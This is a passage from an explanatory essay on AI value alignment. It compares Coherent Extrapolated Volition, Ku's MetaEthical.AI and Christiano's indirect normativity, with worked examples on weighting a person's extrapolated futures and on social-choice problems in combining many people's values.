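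When the future is unpredictable because people have not yet made up their minds, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait. Ku's program instead merges a person's possible futures into one utility function, so it gives an answer even when those futures differ sharply.

The largest omission is "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include conversation and the social influences that make people kinder, not just decisions a person makes alone. Ku extrapolates each brain separately and combines the results only afterwards. A person in one of her simulated continuations may meet others, since every simulation has to take place in some circumstances, but none of the three weights favours futures in which people develop together. If a friend's example makes someone gentler, Ku's program would count this as a distortion unless the person's own standards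 approve of learning that way.

The program also has no equivalent of CEV's self-replacement. Ku has said that ideally one could program in a theory that starts out adequate and eventually revises itself into the correct one, but she presents this as a hope.

### A vengeful man and his three futures

Much depends on the weights. Suppose a man wants revenge on a family that wronged his, although his own standards for choosing values count against revenge. He has only three continuations: he reflects and gives up revenge, he never reflects, or someone drugs him into pacifism. The drugged man scores well on optimality because his original standards recommend his new values, but badly on identity because the drug put them there.

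Ku's summary lists the three weights but gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying them is an assumption, though it is the natural guess. For the man who reflects, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. The other two products are 0.21 and 0.009, so his share of the total is 0.162 ÷ 0.381, or about 43%. The last two columns show the results if we leave out likelihood, or add the three scores instead of multiplying them.

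| Continuation | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Share, multiplied | Share without likelihood | Share, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects and drops revenge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 43% | 68% | 39% |
| Never reflects | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 39% |
| Is drugged into pacifism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 8% | 22% |

The man's brain is the same in all three calculations, but the result depends on how the continuations are weighted. Multiplying the scores gives the continuation that wants revenge a majority of the weight. Leaving out likelihood puts about three quarters of the weight against revenge. Adding the scores also puts most of the weight against revenge, but more than a third of that opposition comes from the drugged man, whom the identity score was supposed to exclude.

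There is a good reason to leave likelihood out. If this man lives among relatives who keep the feud going, he probably won't reflect, but that seems to be a fact about his surroundings and not about what he has reason to value. But without likelihood, the result depends on how we count futures. If we divide "reflects and drops revenge" into one future where he does so in spring and another where he does so in autumn, it counts twice. Weighting futures by likelihood prevents this because the two split the original probability. We could compromise by comparing likelihoods only among futures in which he reflects, but then someone has to define reflection, which Ku wanted to leave to the person's own standards.

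### Telling a distortion from a value

A commenter on Ku's outline asked how the program could distinguish distortions from the values it is meant to identify, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku answers that a distortion is any change in value that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. She expects noise and bias to meet this definition, but the definition does not mention them. She does not count a standard that is outweighed by other standards as a distortion, and compares it to a reason that had some force but was overruled.

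On this definition, whether a change is a distortion depends on what caused it. If someone slips the vengeful man a drug that makes him a pacifist, his pacifism is a distortion. If he takes the drug himself because he has long wished to stop hating, his own standards produced the change, so his identity score should stay high. This seems right, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred and Steve. But the program still has to identify the man's standards, which is difficult. If it misclassifies a habit of self-deception as one of them, it will preserve the self-deception from then on.

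The same commenter suspected that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, so that removing the distortions would leave everyone with the same ideal values. Ku replied that she mostly doesn't believe in norms that hold for all agents. She expects human standards to overlap a great deal because of our shared evolution, with subtle differences from upbringing and environment. Even two people with identical standards could end up with different values if those standards take each person's present state into account.

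Another commenter, in the discussion of her 2021 talk, raised the case of people who don't want to reflect. Competition for status may shape their moral views more than any basic norms do, and may also make them want to keep those views fixed. Ku agreed that status influences what people believe, but said that it is one cause among several and that her program follows only the paths of correct reasoning. A conscious wish to stay the same would carry little weight unless the person's deeper standards supported it.

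This works for someone who refuses to reconsider because he wants to please his friends, but not for someone whose deepest standard is to obey a tradition and never question it. If the vengeful man were like that, refusing to reflect would be optimal by his own standards. Raising that future's optimality from 0.3 to 0.9 gives it about 79% of the weight in the multiplied version, even if the other scores don't change. Ku has to accept this result because she is neutral about the content of people's standards. CEV has a partial remedy, since Yudkowsky calls a volition muddled if a person refuses to consider that he is wrong but would be indignant to find the box empty. The remedy doesn't cover a believer who wouldn't be indignant.

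### Simulating a whole person

The commenter who raised the problem of status preferred designs with fewer metaethical commitments than Ku's. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had proposed one. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it directly. In Christiano's scheme, the AI's utility is whatever number a certain simulated person would output after thinking in an environment with unlimited computing power. The AI would only have to reason about what the output would probably be, without running the simulation.

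The simulated person could create pleasant surroundings and a community of other simulated people to work with, and could take as long as they liked. They could also work out which theory of ethics is correct, so the programmer would not have to choose one. Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

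Ku objected that simulating a whole person reproduces their biases along with their reasoning. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also never overcome their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in such strange circumstances, or gradually become different people. Some readers of Christiano's proposal had similar worries. One thought a person shut in a box to answer a moral question might become resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano pointed out that someone who realised he existed only in a hypothetical situation might change his mind about how much people in such situations matter.

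Ku thought safeguards against all this would be like epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to save a mistaken model of the planets. She considered it cleaner to understand how people reason about values and extrapolate from that alone. She also didn't want to trust any one human's morality, because in hindsight even the most virtuous people in history had serious moral flaws.

Ku had already given up on extracting the standards and applying them directly, and her own continuations are also simulations of brains with all their biases. In the discussion of her outline, she acknowledged that the program must simulate a brain in some specific circumstances and that this "brings its own influences". But her method, unlike Christiano's, scores the results. His scheme would accept the output of a simulated person who had slowly gone mad, while hers would give that future a low identity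 score and rely more on other futures.

This is a real advantage, but it depends on some of a person's continuations being better than others. If they all keep the same blind spot, weighting some more heavily cannot remove it. The scores also have to be accurate, and they come from the same theory the commenter distrusted. Christiano's proposal could lead to a bad outcome if the simulated person reasons badly, and Ku's could if she has misunderstood what good reasoning is.

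### Values that depend on what comes first

Ambitious value learning has no separate step for reflection. If the AI can observe what a person does in any situation, it can observe what they would say after a year of philosophy. But what they say may depend on the order of events. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter said that he would probably have different values if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after. Shah agreed that people who hear convincing argument A but not B may end up with different goals in life from those who hear B but not A. Starting from the present person determines which past counts, but not which arguments they should hear next.

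Another commenter proposed learning values in two stages. The AI would first learn only how a person wants their life to go while they work out what they value. They might want safety, good company, time to think, and no powerful system trying to influence them. The AI would then learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind.

Shah replied that this is still ambitious value learning, with a particular error model in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. He thought this better than most error models but possibly wrong, since people who ask for freedom from manipulation might be better off letting an AI argue with them about their values. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He said he wanted protection from manipulation only because he didn't know how to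 let an AI argue with him safely. Shah accepted that the method would then miss the true utility function, but thought it might come close enough for a great future.

Shah's remaining assumption is that there is a best way to make these judgements. In principle, one could rank everything a person might do, take the best sequence of actions and find a utility function which that sequence maximizes. The commenter who had mentioned Singer found "best" as obscure as "true" here, because he expected that people would always worry about making mistakes by a standard they could not properly describe.

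Ku offers such a standard, but it may not rank one of the two orders of reading above the other. If both futures satisfy a person's standards equally well and are equally faithful and likely, her program gives them equal weight. It then uses a social welfare function to settle the disagreement between the two versions of that person, as it does for disagreements between different people.

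## Combining the values of many people

Coherent extrapolated volition and MetaEthical.AI both need a rule for disagreement, because people's considered values may differ. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory for everyone to find, and Ku also expects some differences to remain. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people would agree, because justifying a desire means giving reasons that others could accept too. The legal scholar Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, thinks it reasonable to doubt this. One person may prefer Renaissance painting because it fits values he has held since childhood, and another may prefer modern painting for the same kind of reason. They could know everything about each other and reason flawlessly without either changing their mind.

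### CEV's rule

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. Coherence increases as more people actively want something, as they want it more strongly, and as their reasons become more settled. It decreases as more people actively oppose the thing, though self-contradictory opposition counts for less. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing these factors.

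The AI needs less agreement to block an outcome than to bring it about. How much it needs also depends on how narrow the range of futures is. It needs a great deal of agreement to steer humanity into one narrow range, but only a little to rule that range out.

In Arbital's example of this rule, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about paperclips, the programmers should suspect that their extrapolation method is flawed.

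Yudkowsky demoted these rules in his addition to the paper because he worried that they would make the programmers' first version too hard to replace. Compromise is a rule about how to make rules, so people who must compromise on everything will struggle to agree to stop. He wanted a side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets a strong enough majority change the rules to everyone else's disadvantage.

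### Whose values count

Coherent extrapolated volition, as described on Arbital, gives equal weight to every living human, including very young children, members of uncontacted tribes, and frozen patients whom doctors might one day revive. This is partly because ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting future seems unfair, and partly because "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on in advance. Animals and the dead get no weight of their own, but the living can decide to protect or include them. A small group that cares strongly about animals should be able to protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting animals.

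A commenter on that page doubted that equal weights were an obvious point of agreement. Others could argue for weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. If the aim is to prevent a fight over AI, equal weights also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to start one.

Yudkowsky considered extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but separate individuals could not redesign the rules that govern them all. He also objected that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind by itself might produce something very different from an adult, because the plan for a baby to become an adult exists in its genes and its parents' minds.

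Ku's program avoids this difficulty by starting from adult brains, as she explains in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The restriction suits her theory, since a baby may have no standards for choosing values. Children's interests would then count only to the extent that adults care about them. Whoever runs the program also decides which brains to include.

### The selfish majority

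Including everyone is risky if most people are selfish even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of humanity cared about niceness. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or might exclude the 20% from future votes. He accepted that CEV allowed this and refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected at least three in ten of them to be mistakes. The programmers could still decline to run the system, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome.

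Arbital later proposed a more elaborate check:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It also extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution.
2. The contributors' extrapolated volition approves or rejects the result for everyone, but cannot amend it.
3. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if they held unchecked power.
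4. The contributors' volition votes on the new result. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The defence of step 3 is that people who would have acted unilaterally against others cannot fairly complain when others exclude them unilaterally. But the check gives contributors a veto that nobody else has, so everyone has equal weight only as long as the contributors can tolerate the result.

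### Bargaining with fanatics

Arbital refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model as a way to let strength of preference count. Bostrom devised it for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates represent each theory in an imaginary parliament, where they bargain and can use their limited influence on whatever matters most to them. In CEV, the delegates would represent people.

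The delegates must bargain as if the winner would be drawn at random, so a view with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning. The vote is not actually random, but the pretence gives majorities a reason to make concessions to minorities. A contribution to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls this the "fake randomization step" and describes the model as far from complete. For instance, the model's designers want to forbid blackmail but have not fully specified what that means.

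*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed that this pretence can give a few fanatics enormous power. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in hell. An ordinary person scores heaven at +1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. If a randomly chosen person decided the future, ordinary people would have a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, so their expected score would be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Their delegates should therefore accept any deal that scores above −0.01, including one in which the fanatics take everything and ordinary people get nothing, which scores 0.

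In Cederborg's example, the fanatics want the AI to punish heretics as harshly as possible, but would accept a lesser punishment if it were nearly certain to happen. The heretics' delegates agree to this to avoid the worst. The lesser punishment can still be almost unimaginably terrible, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. A ban on blackmail would not help, because the fanatics sincerely want the harshest punishment.

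Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. He agreed that delegates should not bargain from a random-dictator baseline, in which a randomly chosen person takes control if the delegates fail to agree. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg points out that dropping the pretence would let any solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. He suggests that the AI ignore any preference about a particular person, Steve, unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI considering it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone. But the rule requires a definition of well-being and of which preferences are "about" Steve, and people disagree about both.

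### Ku's "center of gravity"

Ku's program combines people's values without bargaining. It first has to make the values comparable, because each person's utility function is written in the concepts of that person's own brain. Ann may want "the mayor" to be safe while Ben wants "my brother" to be safe, and the mayor may be Ben's brother. Two parents may each want "my child" to be happy but mean different children. The program therefore replaces each concept with what it refers to in the world, and Ku calls the result an extensional utility function.

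A social welfare function then combines people's utility functions. In the form that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951, which Nebel (2023) sets out, such a function takes one ranking from each person and returns a single overall ranking. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku compares her social welfare function to "choosing a center of gravity" between people's utility functions, but she gives no formula there. This is a large gap in a project that aims to be exact, since different functions can produce very different futures from the same people's values.

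Ku uses this function twice, first within each person and then across people, and this can give a different result from merging everyone's continuations at once. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each have three equally weighted continuations. Two of Ann's and two of Ben's prefer X to Y, and the other five, including all of Carl's, prefer Y to X. If the function follows the majority whenever there are only two options, Ann and Ben each count as preferring X, so X wins by two people to one. Merging all nine continuations at once would choose Y.

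In CEV, the spread in Ann's and Ben's futures would weaken their contribution to coherence. But in Ku's procedure, a person whose futures are split almost evenly can count as much as one whose futures all agree, at least with a function that uses only rankings.

Ku's procedure also ranks outcomes that people will never agree on. CEV would not intervene in people's choice of pizza toppings, but Ku's AI would have a preference about them. It would let people pick their own toppings only if the combined ranking favoured outcomes in which people choose for themselves.

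### Two objections from 2019

A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* noticed that Ku's social welfare function ranked outcomes without scoring them, and asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and a 50% chance of either the best or the worst. A ranking alone doesn't determine the choice. Suppose two people rank three outcomes in the same order and both score the worst 0 and the best 1, but one scores the middle outcome 0.3 and the other 0.7. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the first person would gamble and the second would take the middle outcome.

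Ku called this a "nice catch" and said she would probably have people's utility functions rank lotteries (gambles over outcomes) as well as the outcomes themselves. This would distinguish the two people, because only one of them ranks the gamble above the middle outcome. An AI needs such a ranking, since it rarely knows exactly what its actions will cause. But a rule that counts disagreements would need a new way to count, because there are infinitely many lotteries.

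The same commenter also objected that the compromise depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. If everyone agrees that two outcomes are the same and we merge them, the "relative distances between preference orderings" change. The mention of distances suggests a rule that picks the ranking closest to everyone's, such as Kemeny's rule. Kemeny's rule counts one disagreement each time a person would put a pair of outcomes in the opposite order from the ranking, and picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total.

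Suppose 4 people rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as A, B, C, while 5 rank them B, C, A and 4 rank them C, A, B. The ranking B, C, A conflicts with the 8 people who prefer A to B, the 4 who prefer C to B and the 4 who prefer A to C, for a total of 16 disagreements. Every other ranking has at least 18.

If we divide B into two outcomes that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, such as whether a certain beach has an odd or even number of grains of sand, everyone ranks the two versions next to each other. Every disagreement about B then counts twice.

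| Combined ranking | Disagreements with B as one outcome | Disagreements with B as two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 18 | 27 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 28 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 32 |

A moves from last place to first, although nobody's values have changed.

Ku replied that her initial version takes the division as given. The answer is then definite but no less arbitrary, because whatever supplies the division helps decide whose values prevail. A very detailed model of the world could make the result more arbitrary still. If it lists every physical variation as a separate outcome, a result that could happen in a million ways may count far more than one that could happen in ten.

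### Arrow's theorem

The example with 13 people also shows why rankings are hard to combine. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so the majorities go round in a circle. Arrow proved that no clever rule can fully escape such trouble. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet three conditions:

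- If everyone prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
- The combined order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Kemeny's rule breaks the second condition. It put B above A in the original example. If everyone moved C to the bottom of their ranking but kept A and B in the same order, 8 people would rank A, B, C and 5 would rank B, A, C. The rule would then put A above B.

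If Ku's function uses only rankings and must work for any set of people, it has to give up one of these conditions too. This does not make her project impossible, because the second is the most controversial and she could reject it. She would then have to accept that people's feelings about one outcome can affect the order of two others.

Adler asks what happens if the combined ranking may leave some options unranked. He considers idealised moral advisers, who resemble extrapolated people. If the advisers could hold any rankings and everyone's counts equally, conditions like Arrow's leave only what he calls the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser thinks so. Two options are not comparable if advisers disagree about which is better, so a single dissenter among billions would be enough to leave them unranked.

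Some disagreements may be impossible for idealised people, since it is hard to imagine an adviser who prefers the torture of more babies to the torture of fewer. Excluding such rankings allows other rules for combining values, including majority vote. But Adler finds that a consistency condition and one other mild assumption lead back to unanimity.

CEV resembles the Unanimity Rule in giving no result where people disagree, but it doesn't give everyone a veto, because a strong majority can outweigh weak opposition. This is possible because CEV uses strength of preference, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

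### Comparing strength between people

Using the strength of people's values requires a common scale. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) describes two extremes in the literature. Some models assume that we can compare people's well-being precisely. Others assume that we cannot compare it at all, which makes all outcomes equally desirable if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Pivato develops a compromise in which only some comparisons are possible, and shows that even very weak assumptions can exclude many of those outcomes.

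A person's ranking of lotteries would show how much they value a middle outcome relative to their own best and worst. It would not give Ku a common scale, because it would not show whether one person's worst is as bad as another's. We could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but someone who barely cares about anything would then count as caring as much as anyone else. Including an unimaginably severe punishment on the scale, as in Cederborg's example of the heretics, would also shrink the difference between a good life and a lesser punishment to almost nothing.

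Ignoring the strength of people's preferences is also a problem, because a rule that follows the majority whenever there are two options would let 51% of people override the other 49% for the sake of a trivial preference. The group that cares deeply about animals would lose to a majority that is only slightly amused.

Ambitious value learning mostly concerns one person and leaves open how to combine the values of many. An AI could learn a separate utility function for each person, but it would still need a way to compare the functions. If a utility function explains someone's best choices, the same function multiplied by ten explains them equally well. Adding up the learned functions would give the second version ten times the influence, although the person's choices give no reason to prefer it.

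### The choice of rule is a moral choice

Even with a common scale, people disagree about fairness. AI Safety Book's *Social Welfare Functions* distinguishes utilitarian functions, which add up everyone's well-being, from prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1 units of well-being, and another gives them 5 each. The first policy has the higher utilitarian total, 11 to 10. If we add the square roots instead, which is one way to give the worse off more weight, the second policy has the higher total, about 4.5 to 4.2.

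Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that every method of combining people's views requires moral decisions. Someone must decide whose views count, how to measure people's preferences and which procedure combines them. Developers often hope to avoid settling moral philosophy first by building an AI that reflects what people collectively want. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This approach still depends on those moral decisions, though they can be hard to see in the trained model.

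They illustrate the choices with a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child but also documents the horrors of war and has great historical importance. Suppose removing it scores 3 moral points and keeping it scores 4. If any positive score makes an action permissible, the system may do either. If historical preservation matters most, it must keep the picture. Asking the public would still leave a choice between combining people's scores, their views on what is permissible or their final decisions.

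Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Some initial rule is needed even if extrapolated people are asked how they would want to settle their disagreements, because they may disagree about that too. Ku's program also needs an initial rule. A person's standards for choosing values may include views about fairness, but the program must already have a social welfare function before it can combine different people's views.

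People could also bias the result by manipulating a society's values before an AI system measures them. Seth Baum (2024) warns of this in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* and includes CEV among the approaches at risk. Extrapolation offers some protection, because people might give up a planted belief once they knew more. Ku's identity score offers less, because propaganda may already have changed someone's deepest standards by the time the program starts.
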